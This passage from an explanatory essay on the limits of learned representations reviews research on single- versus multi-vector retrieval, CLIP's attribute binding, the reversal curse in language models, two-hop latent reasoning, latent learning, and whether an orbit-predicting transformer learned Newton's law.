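Another cause is *drowning*, in which irrelevant documents outscore the right ones by chance as the collection grows. Suppose each liked thing has a random direction in 1,024 dimensions, and a person's vector is the sum of 48 of these, scaled to length 1. The query about quokkas scores about 1/√48 ≈ 0.14 against someone who likes them. Its scores against everyone else average about 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√1,024 ≈ 0.03. Among 50,000 people, the highest of these chance scores is about 0.13, only slightly below the score of a correct match. If each person instead had a separate vector for each thing they like, the right people would score 1 and nobody else would score much above 0.1.

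S and colleagues prove a similar contrast for their own simple models. But in this calculation, 4,096 dimensions would halve the accidental scores and make the correct answers easy to find, even with one vector per person. Actual models of that size still fail, so their encoders arrange the documents worse for this task than random directions would.

### Several vectors per document

Models in the style of ColBERT keep a vector for every token of the query and of the document. Each query vector is matched with the most similar document vector, and the score is the average of these best matches:

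score(Q, P) = average over q in Q of (maximum over p in P of q·p)

Until 2026 nobody had proved that multiple vectors per document can express more than a single vector of the same total size. Jayaram (2026) proved this for the scores themselves in *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings*. If each document has up to m vectors, single vectors that reproduce every score to within ε need at least (ε²m)^(c/ε) dimensions in the worst case, where c is a positive constant. For a fixed small error, this grows faster than the total size of the original vectors. A known method achieves the same accuracy using m raised to a power proportional to 1/ε² as the number of dimensions.

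However, search needs only the right order, not the scores. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) showed that Jayaram's hard case is easy by this standard, because single vectors of modest size can rank all its relevant documents first. The paper then gave a different case that is hard even when only the order matters.

The queries work like the filters in an online shop. Suppose someone wants a jacket in black or navy, in wool or cotton, and in size M or L. With several vectors, each requirement gets its own query vector and each property of a jacket gets its own document vector. Taking the maximum over the jacket's vectors implements "or", because a requirement gets its full score if at least one acceptable property is present, and more matches add nothing. Averaging over the requirements then implements "and", because the average reaches its highest value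 only if every requirement gets its full score.

A single inner product that counts matches can't do this. A wool jacket that comes in black and navy but only in size S has three matches, and so does a black wool jacket in size M. Better-designed single vectors might avoid this mistake, but Agarwal and colleagues prove that in general they need a great many dimensions. For queries with m requirements and 4m² options in each, the number of dimensions for single vectors grows exponentially with m, while the total size of the multi-vector format grows only as m⁶. The sign-rank limit of 2k + 1 doesn't guarantee a small number of dimensions here, because nearly every document in this construction is relevant to any given query, which makes k very large.

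The result is about growth, and its constants are far from practical. Even with two requirements, the construction describes each document by about 772 million yes-or-no properties, and its collection includes a document for every combination of them.

Agarwal and colleagues also made a benchmark, ANDOR, with the same kind of query at a realistic scale. Its 50,000 fictional products have properties from 20 categories, such as colour and material, with 20 possible values in each. A test query sets requirements in seven to nine categories and has exactly two correct products. Many of the wrong products fail only one requirement.

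Before fine-tuning, GTE-ModernColBERT's recall in the top 2 was 81% higher than that of the best single-vector model. Averaged over all settings, its recall in the top 2 was about twice that of the two single-vector models fine-tuned with it. The cleanest comparison uses Jina Embeddings v4, which can produce either one vector or several from the same network. After joint fine-tuning, its recall with several vectors was 105% higher in the top 2 and 62% higher in the top 100 than with one vector.

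The scores on ANDOR are good evidence that several vectors work better than one when everything else is equal. Agarwal and colleagues call this result their strongest evidence for a fundamental gap in what the two formats can represent, but the scores don't show that this test is beyond single vectors of reasonable size. Each test query has only two correct products, so five dimensions would be enough, as they are for LIMIT. The theorem does show that some tasks of this type are beyond single vectors of reasonable size.

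### Red cars and black balls

The same format also connects images with text. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has one encoder for images and one for text, and training gives matching images and captions similar vectors. CLIP often confuses which object has which property. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that more training can't fix this. They claim that a vector space of this type that represents basic descriptions correctly can't also handle which attribute belongs to which object, where objects are, or negation.

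Their argument about attributes has three steps. Write i(…) for the vector of an image and t(…) for the vector of a text.

1. The vector for a picture of a car and a ball should be as similar as possible to those for a car and for a ball, and as dissimilar as possible to those of all other objects. If the vectors of all objects add up to about zero, the best choice points in the direction of i(car) + i(ball).
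2. Colour shifts an object's vector slightly towards the word for the colour, so i(red car) = (1 − δ)·i(car) + p·t(red), where δ is small. If "red" is equally similar to cars and balls, p is the same for both. Black works in the same way, with an amount q.
3. The vector for a red car and a black ball is then proportional to (1 − δ)·(i(car) + i(ball)) + p·t(red) + q·t(black). A black car and a red ball give exactly the same sum.

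The merging criterion then implies that no scoring rule applied to that vector can separate the two scenes. Kang and colleagues add that this still holds when the second step includes random noise.

The argument's weak point is its first step. The conditions for basic descriptions are only inequalities, such as the requirement that the picture be more similar to "car" than to "dog". Adding a small component that records which object is red would leave all these inequalities true and still keep the two scenes apart. The contradiction appears only because the first step requires the best possible position instead of one that is good enough. The argument does show that training which rewards only similarity to the objects present would lose the pairing of colours and objects, but it doesn't show that every shared space must lose it.

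The argument about negation also depends on its requirements. Kang and colleagues require "not x" to be less similar to "x" than any other text is, and they derive from their conditions that the vector for "not x" must be −t(x), the exact opposite of the vector for "x". "Not a car" and "not a ball" are then exactly as similar to each other as "a car" and "a ball" are. This contradicts another of their requirements, that the negated pair be more similar because most things are neither a car nor a ball.

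Their remedy again keeps more vectors. It compares every caption token with every image patch, and a small trained network scores the resulting grid of similarities. CLIP itself stays unchanged. Accuracy rose from 30.5% to 63.7% on a test of spatial relations and from 20.2% to 39.9% on a test of attributes. Guessing scores 25% on both. CLIP's encoders had evidently computed useful information about the arrangement that comparing only the two final vectors doesn't use. But part of the gain may come from training the new network on examples that included deliberately misleading captions.

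### Good vectors that encoders don't find

When a search model fails, either no suitable vectors exist or its encoder doesn't produce them. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They kept a model's document vectors fixed and searched, for each query, for a vector u that would rank the correct documents first, so that u·(v_p − v_w) > 0 for every correct document p and wrong document w. The search uses the right answers, so it gives a ceiling for real encoders. They then compared this ceiling with the recall of trained query encoders in the top k results, where k is the number of correct documents for each query.

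On most of the 20 datasets tested, the ceiling was above 95%, even with the 768-dimensional vectors of DistilBERT, a small and fairly old model. Trained encoders rarely exceeded 50% on new queries and were often below 25%. On LIMIT, the ceiling was 100%. A fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 2,560 dimensions got 100% on its training queries and 6.8% on new ones, although all the correct documents had appeared in training. A fine-tuned model with several vectors got 99.8% on the new queries.

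The clearest exception was a collection about COVID-19 whose queries have nearly 500 correct documents each on average. The search reached only 49% there with DistilBERT's vectors and 74% with the larger ones from Qwen3. One would expect a real limit of the format to appear in this collection, since the required number of dimensions grows with k, the number of correct documents per query.

The effect of vector length also suggests that learning is often the obstacle. In *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) trained encoders that produce vectors with between 32 and 28,672 dimensions. Longer vectors kept improving results on tasks like those in training, though by less and less, and made results worse on some unfamiliar tasks. A longer vector can express anything a shorter one can, because the encoder could set the extra dimensions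 to zero, so any decline has to come from what the encoder learned.

Wikum and colleagues also prove that learning to compute query vectors can be hard in principle. In their construction, each keyword is either present in a query or absent, and every document has a code of 0s and 1s. Each digit of a query's target code is 1 if the query contains an odd number of keywords from some hidden subset, so changing one keyword can completely change the right answers. A small network with one hidden layer could compute perfect query vectors, but any learner that works only from estimated averages over the data needs exponentially many such estimates to do noticeably better than guessing.

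This is the parity problem again, and a learner can still solve it quickly using equations built from individual examples. The theorem covers gradient descent only under certain conditions on precision and batch size, and Wikum and colleagues call their task contrived. But the theorem shows that training isn't guaranteed to find good vectors, even when a small network can compute them.

The remedy depends on why the search fails. If no vectors of a given length can produce the required rankings with a usable margin, better training won't help. The designer then has to add dimensions, keep several vectors per document, or use a stronger model, such as a language model that reads the candidate documents. On LIMIT and most of the other datasets, suitable vectors exist, so a better encoder could in principle succeed with the same format. Keeping several vectors can help there too, because a model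 that compares tokens directly doesn't have to learn to combine 48 likes into one vector.

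## How facts are stored in weights and what can then be asked

A language model without a search index can get facts only from its prompt and its weights. For any fact missing from the prompt, the weights are the representation, training is the encoder, and the model running on the question is the reader.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that the order of words in the training text can decide which questions this reader answers. They invented celebrities, each with a unique description such as "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences about them. In one group of 30 facts the name always came first, and in another group of 30 the description did. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The questions then came in both orders:

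| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is partly due to strict marking, because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. When a fact had been stated with the name first and the question contained the description, GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Changing the model size, using a much larger dataset and adding facts stated in both orders made no difference.

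A similar gap appeared with real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, for example Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. When asked to name the child of those parents, it succeeded 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This comparison is less controlled, because outsiders don't know how often GPT-4's training text put the parent first, and OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold information about private people. But Llama-1 models without such training had the same difficulty.

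The weights contain the information needed to answer the reverse question, at least for facts the model can recite forwards. Someone could ask the model to describe every celebrity in turn and stop when it describes one as the director of "A Journey Through Time". Similarly, a printed telephone directory is sorted by name, so finding a person's number takes seconds, but finding the owner of a number may mean reading the whole book. GPT-4 can easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, so the difficulty is in retrieving the fact from the weights.

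*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that recall is the bottleneck for facts stored in the weights. A model that hasn't learned to reverse facts can still answer a reversed question if its training text stated that fact in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) expected the failure on reversed questions to persist even with training on the entire internet, because mentions are concentrated on a few things, leaving most with very few.

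### Why the reverse entry is missing

A standard language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Training on "A is B" therefore makes B more likely after A, but it doesn't directly make A more likely after B, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. In a simplified one-layer model, one block of the weight matrix maps As to Bs and another maps Bs to As. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that training only on forward facts updates the first block but leaves the second at zero, so given B, the right A scores no higher than the wrong ones.

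A different training objective can change this. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. Golovneva and colleagues kept the usual objective but trained on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order, leaving names intact.

Such methods might give the model one entry that works in both directions, or they might add a second one-way entry. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found more support for the second possibility. The methods they tested worked only when training required the model to predict the missing entity itself, and their probe results were consistent with forward and reverse facts being stored as separate entries. Training of this kind helps a model answer the reverse question, but doesn't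 necessarily give it a more flexible store of facts.

A model could also avoid the problem by learning reversal as a general rule, since its training text contains many facts in both orders. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, investigated why models don't do this. They trained ordinary transformers on artificial facts in which every entity had its own embedding. The training data contained each fact in both directions for one set of entities, but in only one direction for another. The models learned the rule and applied it to the second set, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

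Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0.0%. They suggest two causes, both failures of *binding*, which here means joining everything a system stores about one thing.

The first suggested cause is that the model represents the same person inconsistently as input and as output. When a model reads "Tom Smith", its lower layers build a vector for him from the tokens, and when it is about to write his name, its upper layers compute a vector that produces it. Nothing in ordinary training makes these two vectors match, so what the model learns about Tom Smith as an answer may be of no use when he is the subject of the question.

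The other is entanglement. Suppose two names produce the hidden activations α and β in a layer that computes the entities' vectors a and b. If g_a and g_b are the gradients of the loss for those vectors and η is the step size, one training step changes a by

−η‖α‖²·g_a − η(α·β)·g_b

The second term is zero only if the two activation patterns don't overlap. When two people share a first name, learning something about one also shifts the vector for the other.

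To test the idea about consistency, Wang and Sun had a model predict the internal vector of the next entity instead of its name. Reversal then worked fairly well, though less so in deeper models and when more entities shared a name token. Adding a memory layer that keeps a separate entry for each name improved reversal further. The same layer did not help a standard transformer, which suggests that inconsistency is the first obstacle. Both remedies rely on knowledge the designers put in by hand. They had to know where in the network the entity vectors would be, and the memory layer would hinder the model if one person had two names.

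### Lookup tables and maps

The one-way block of weights is an example of *associative memory*. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) contrast this with *geometric memory* in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They treat facts as links between items in a graph. The embedding of item u is denoted Φ(u).

In associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary labels, nearly at right angles to one another, and a matrix W holds the links. The model scores v as an answer to u by computing

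Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W is the sum of Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over all stored pairs.

The score is high for stored pairs and about zero for all others. In geometric memory there is no separate table. The score is simply

Φ(u)·Φ(v)

and training has placed the embeddings so that this inner product reflects how close two items are in the whole graph, even if they never appeared together.

If W stores the three links of the chain a–b–c–d from left to right, multiplying a's vector by W gives b's vector. Multiplying again gives c's, and a third multiplication gives d's. The direct score for a and d is 0, the same as for a and an item from an unrelated chain, so a reader can connect a to d only by doing all three lookups in order.

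The geometric version represents the four items as arrows of length 1 at angles of 0°, 20°, 40° and 60°, with other chains in directions perpendicular to all of these. The inner product of two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0.94 for a and b, 0.77 for a and c, 0.50 for a and d, and 0 for a and anything in another chain. One comparison of a with d is now enough to tell that d belongs to a's chain and roughly how far along it is.

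An inner product is also the same in both directions, so a memory of exactly this form could not have a reversal curse. By itself, however, it couldn't record which of two linked people is the parent.

### Finding a path from memory

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested whether trained models use such a geometry on the *path-star* graph, in which thousands of separate arms, each a chain of the same length, run outward from a single root. The model receives the last node of an arm and must output the path from the root to that node. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, where the model must choose the right arm out of thousands. After that, only one node can continue the path at each step.

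The training data contained every link in the graph, in both directions, and complete paths for 75% of the arms. For the other arms, it contained the links but no paths. The graphs had 5,000 arms of length 5, or 10,000 arms of length 6 or 10, so a random guess at the first step had a 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

A 12-layer transformer trained from scratch got far more of the held-out paths right than chance, with up to 100% accuracy. It also succeeded when training on paths gave feedback only on the first step. Mamba, which has a different architecture, also succeeded.

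With a lookup table, finding the first step requires tracing the arm back from the end node link by link, without writing out the intermediate steps. Learning to do this from the final answer alone should be extremely hard, because a learner that has most of the lookups right does no better than one that has none right. With a geometric memory, the model only has to compare the end node with the root's neighbours and pick the closest.

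The embeddings fit the geometric explanation. The last node of an arm lay closer to the first node of its own arm than to the first nodes of other arms, even in a model trained only on single links. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings at their random starting values, the transformer failed to learn the path task in 50,000 passes through the data. They call this preliminary evidence because it doesn't rule out a learnable associative solution.

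Reversed links were essential on these large graphs. When trained only on outward links, the model struggled to produce paths in either direction. When trained only on inward links, it could often produce a path from the end of an arm to the root, especially on the smaller graphs, but it failed from the root to the end, which requires choosing an arm. So the geometry did not prevent the reversal curse in practice, even though the inner product is symmetric. On tiny graphs, a geometry formed from links in only one direction, and the paper leaves open whether large graphs need the reversed links to form the geometry or to retrieve answers from it.

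The same task is much harder when each prompt lists the links of a new graph with new labels. Transformers trained on next-token prediction then choose an arm at random, even when there are only a few arms. They quickly learn to continue a path by finding the next link in the list, which leaves the first step to be learned in isolation. The model that stored its graph in the weights could still learn it that way, likely because its graph stayed the same throughout training, so training could gradually fit the embeddings to the graph's structure. A model given a new graph in the prompt has only one pass through its layers to process it.

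### What geometry costs

Geometric recall is only approximate. In the chain above, a's neighbour b scores 0.94 and c scores 0.77, and in a crowded space a little noise could reverse their order. The facts also depend on one another, because moving b to correct one link changes its distance to everything else. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect this to make single facts harder to edit or delete, and they warn that a model might invent a link between two items merely because their embeddings are close.

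It is also unclear why a model would store facts in this way. The paper tests four explanations that might seem obvious:

- *Training on paths requires it.* Training on single links alone also produces a geometry.
- *The network has no room for a lookup table.* On tiny graphs, the same networks store all the links associatively when their embeddings are frozen.
- *A geometry is easier to find.* On a tiny path-star graph, a lookup table formed in two training steps and a geometry took about 100.
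- *A geometry is more compact.* For 1,000 items in a ring, a table of links needs about 10,000 bits, while two coordinates for each item need about 18,000.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues made some progress by studying a simpler network with only an embedding layer and an output layer. Its embeddings converge to the graph's leading *eigenvectors*, patterns that change slowly from one node to the next and so carry information about the graph's overall shape. The network learned these patterns even when it had plenty of dimensions. But it can't hold a lookup table of the usual kind, so it doesn't explain why deeper networks, which can hold one, learn a geometry instead. They call this open question the "memorization puzzle".

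### Combining two facts

People often ask questions that depend on two facts the model learned separately. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with 693 invented triples. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 triples, the fine-tuning data included both facts and the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" For the other 243, it included only the two facts.

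The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models learned the single facts, and they usually answered the new combined questions if they could write out the intermediate step. Without it, they did no better than chance. The results for Llama 3 8B depended on where the two facts came from:

| Source of the two facts | Combined answer without written steps |
|---|---|
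| Separate training documents, both facts invented | At chance |
| The same training document | Above chance |
| The prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, one known from original training | About 20% |

In the last case, for example, the model had learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala and had to name Scala's creator. It recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If it could always combine two facts it could recall separately, it would have scored about 65% instead of 20%. The 20% score still shows that the model can combine facts internally, because no earlier text could have contained the answer.

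The failures may be caused by the order in which the facts are stored. A transformer runs through its layers once, so if the fact about Russ is in a later layer than the fact about Hay, the name "Hay" becomes available too late to look up the fact about Hay. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained facts like the one about Russ into the lower layers and facts like the one about Hay into the layers above them, but the model still failed. Even random placement should put about half the pairs in the right order, which would give far better scores than the ones they saw.

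Their own hypothesis is that the vector that leads the model to write "Hay" may be unsuitable for looking up facts about Hay, because the model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns about Russ, but to start from "Hay" as an input when it learns about Hay. Wang and Sun proposed a similar explanation for reversal. Writing the name out solves this because the model then reads it back as an ordinary token.

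Zhang and Chen (2026) provide strong evidence for this hypothesis in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. A standard transformer answered almost none of their two-step questions when the intermediate entity had never appeared in a two-step training example. They then built networks that run their layers twice and pass the intermediate entity to the second run as a token embedding. This format let two of the three versions answer these questions almost perfectly when training covered only the answers. With training on every token, as in real language models, accuracy rose and then declined, although the model could still recall both facts.

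Models can fail to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question that required combining one of each. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but only when the prompt contained no unrelated text.

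### Facts that training never needed

In experiments that began in the 1920s, rats explored a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty, and ignored the food and water in it. Later, when they were hungry, they ran straight to the food. Psychologists call this *latent learning*, because the rats had learned something of no use to them at the time. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks mostly lack this ability, and that the reversal curse is one case of this wider problem.

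Suppose a model trains on a document together with a question about it and the answer. The model may also have learned, from other documents, how to answer a second kind of question. Lampinen and colleagues claim that it will generally be unable to answer the second question about this document from its weights, even if it could easily do so with the document in its prompt. For example, a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" and the question "Whom did Plato teach?" can later answer that question without the text, but it needs the text in its prompt to answer "Who taught Aristotle?"

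The clearest test used codebooks, each mapping 40 symbols to code symbols. Some training documents listed a codebook's definitions, and others used it to encode a message. In certain codebooks, some symbols appeared in the definitions but never in a message. The trained model could recite those definitions when given the codebook's name, and it could encode the symbols correctly with the definitions in its prompt. It scored close to zero when it had to encode them without the definitions in its prompt, because the weights stored the information in a format that it could use for recitation but not for encoding.

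When the researchers put the relevant document back into the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, the model did very well on the codebooks and on a similar test with reversed facts. To do this, it needed training documents in which earlier text helped to predict later text. Without them, it scored about 6% on codebooks and 12% on reversals. Agents in simulated mazes also got better at reaching objects they had often passed but never had as a goal, though they remained far from perfect. In all these tests, the researchers chose the relevant document. A real system would have to find it first, and searching by embedding has the limits described earlier.

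One could instead prepare the weights for more questions. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) improved results by adding to the training data inferences a model can draw when the documents are in its prompt. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, this means deciding at training time which questions might matter later, whereas keeping the documents avoids that decision.

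A codebook is better kept in the prompt because the question needs only one entry, which attention can find and copy. Answering the path question in a path-star graph requires following many links in sequence. The graph is better stored in the weights, where slow training can arrange its fixed set of nodes so that a single comparison replaces the whole sequence.

### From symbols to sentences

The path-star experiments gave every node its own token, which is the favourable case in Wang and Sun's experiments. Their transformers learned to reverse facts about entities that had their own embeddings, but scored zero when the entities' names were made of shared tokens. Most real names are made of shared tokens, so a geometry that forms easily over single-token nodes may form less well, or not at all, over people and places in ordinary text. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call the extension to natural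 language "highly non-trivial" for this reason, and because text expresses relations in many ways. Their models were also small to mid-sized, without large-scale pretraining, and the graphs had simple shapes. When they added a fork at every node, accuracy stayed above chance, but was much lower if the held-out paths shared no early part with the training paths.

Natural text can also be easier for models than artificial data. Lampinen and colleagues trained models on a more realistic set of facts about categories, in which similar things had similar properties. A model that has never read that eagles have wings can guess it from what it has read about other birds. The models handled reversed facts fairly well with such cues, even without a document in the prompt, but their scores dropped when the wrong answer choices shared the same cues.

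The best evidence about large models comes from odd combinations of real facts, which are unlikely to have appeared together in any text. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* uses questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Without writing out any steps, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions correctly. Claude Opus 4, an older model, got 31% and 7%. The total failure that Balesni and colleagues found with invented facts therefore doesn't predict how large models handle well-known ones. We can't tell from these scores how the facts are stored, because a model could reach them by looking up one fact after another in successive layers, with no geometry that spans the facts.

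## Correct predictions without reusable structure

The fourth premise of the argument is that training shapes a representation to answer the questions used in training, so the representation may be poorly suited to other questions. Planetary orbits are a good test of this premise because we can predict them in two very different ways.

In the early 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Anyone with enough observations of a planet can fit an ellipse to them and predict later positions by continuing around it. Isaac Newton's method starts from the masses, positions and velocities at a single moment. The Sun and the planet attract each other with a force

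F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The force determines how the planet's velocity changes, and repeating the calculation in small steps traces out the same ellipse.

A fitted ellipse and Newton's method predict the same position for Mars next year. But the ellipse can't be used to work out what would happen if the Sun suddenly lost half its mass. In Newton's method, changing one number, the Sun's mass, shows that a planet on a circular orbit would escape.

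### Teaching an orbit predictor about forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). Each sequence listed the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at weekly or half-yearly intervals, and the model learned to predict the next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² > 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than if it had predicted that the planets stay still.

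Vafa and colleagues developed the *inductive bias probe* to find out whether the model had also learned Newton's quantities. A small set of examples never determines the answers for other inputs, so every learner must favour some functions over others when it extrapolates, and these preferences are its inductive bias. A model that has learned the states of a domain should favour functions of those states. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The probe fine-tunes the model separately on many small artificial datasets whose outputs depend only on the state, then compares its predictions for other inputs.

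The simplest version is for a finite number of states and yes-or-no outputs. Let φ(x) be the state that input x leads to, and m(x) the fine-tuned model's prediction. Over all the datasets and pairs of inputs, the two measures are

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R-IB is high if the model gives the same prediction for inputs that share a state, and D-IB is high if its predictions distinguish inputs in different states. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, a model that always answers "yes" has high R-IB even though it can't distinguish any states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

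Because orbits vary continuously, the researchers evaluated the transformer on them by comparing it with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state, using 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

They then trained the model on forces directly. Given 1% of the true force vectors in our own solar system, the transformer predicted the rest poorly, while the oracle predicted them well. Next, they fine-tuned the transformer on the sizes of the forces in thousands of solar systems, and had a program search for a short formula that matched its predictions. They ran the search on five samples of test data:

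| Sample | Best formula for the transformer's predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The same search found Newton's law all five times when it was run on the oracle's predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned model and the same kind of solar system. The table is better evidence that no simple law fits the model's predictions than that the model contains five laws.

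Some of the required information was also missing. A sun outweighs its planets by so much that a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, yet the force is proportional to that mass. By the merging criterion, no reader can work out the size of the force from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by rescaling the force vectors within each system in the first test and giving the model two labelled points from every test system in the second. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose positions reveal both masses because both bodies move visibly. The results were just as poor, with m₁/exp(r) as the best formula, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

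Failing such a test doesn't prove that a model lacks the law. Vafa and colleagues tested three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a list of 450 planetary positions with the force at ten of them, without saying that the ten values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor, although Newton's law had surely appeared many times in their training data.

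### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to two simpler domains. In one, a marker moves along a line of up to five positions, and each token is a step left, a step right or a pause. The other was Othello. After training, each model's preferred next token was legal every time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello. The probe gave the following scores, with "none" for a network that learned the probe's small datasets from a random start:

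| Network | Earlier training | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | Next token | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent design) | None | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM | Next token | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Learning to predict Othello moves did not make the transformer more consistent across move sequences that reach the same board position, and made it worse at distinguishing different positions. This is compatible with the near-perfect linear probes of an Othello network described earlier, because a model can encode the board in its activations without relying on it when learning a new task.

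The models tended to distinguish boards by their legal next moves, which is close to what they were trained to predict. Many different boards allow the same next moves, and a model that only has to predict legal moves can treat those boards alike, much as a value-equivalent model ignores wet floors. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. The gap was in the same direction for all five types of network. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one.

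However, the earlier training did help with some new questions about the board. When fine-tuned to identify which colour had more discs, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The figures were 96.5% and 85.5% for whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half. The probe is a harsher test because it assigns "yes" or "no" to each board at random, so a learner gains nothing from knowing most of the squares, whereas a count of discs is nearly right even if a few squares are wrong. The premise is therefore a matter of degree, since training on legal moves prepared the transformer well for one kind of new question and badly for another.

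### Seven thousand unrelated positions

The orbit model's input encoding partly caused its failure with forces. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the embeddings of these tokens start random. The model therefore begins with no information about which intervals are close together and has to learn this from the data.

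Liu and colleagues examined the trained model that Vafa's group had released. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token embeddings with an R² of only about 0.86. The embeddings of points on a circular orbit formed a fuzzy cloud. The four quarters of the circle were recognisable, but the order within each was badly distorted. Newton's law depends on the distance r, which a model can't calculate accurately from inaccurate positions. However, the probe tested only what could be read linearly from the embeddings. Since the model predicted positions so precisely, its later layers presumably recovered much of what the probe missed.

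To see when a good map forms, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on a simpler problem, points moving back and forth along a line as a sine wave. The error of the map followed a scaling law:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Here V is the number of different position tokens and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Doubling V multiplies the error by about 2.5, and offsetting this takes about 2.2 times as much data. Longer embedding vectors helped only up to about eight dimensions. The formula fits the small experiments closely but does not extend to large ones. With 7,000 position tokens and 20 billion training tokens, it gives an error below one in a million, but the released model's error was 0.14. Liu and colleagues themselves saw progress slow sharply with 7,000 position tokens and up to 100 million training tokens.

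An alternative to tokens is to give the model the coordinates as continuous numbers. Vafa's group had tried this and got worse predictions. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to accumulating errors. When a model continues an orbit, it reads its own predictions as input, and with continuous numbers small mistakes can grow without limit. Their predicted planets often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. To remedy this, they added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the model learned to predict the true next position from a slightly wrong history. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every dataset size they tried.

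Even so, the model did not become Newtonian. What decided this was the length of its *context*, the number of earlier positions it could use. Newton's method needs only two, because over a short time step Δt the next position is approximately

rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ + a(rᵢ)·Δt²

where a is the acceleration that the force produces. Liu and colleagues trained models with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for the force and for the measurements of the ellipse, such as its length and width:

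| What the probe predicts | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | R² ≈ 0.999 | R² ≈ 0.9 |
| Measurements of the ellipse | R² ≈ 0.9 | R² ≈ 0.998 |

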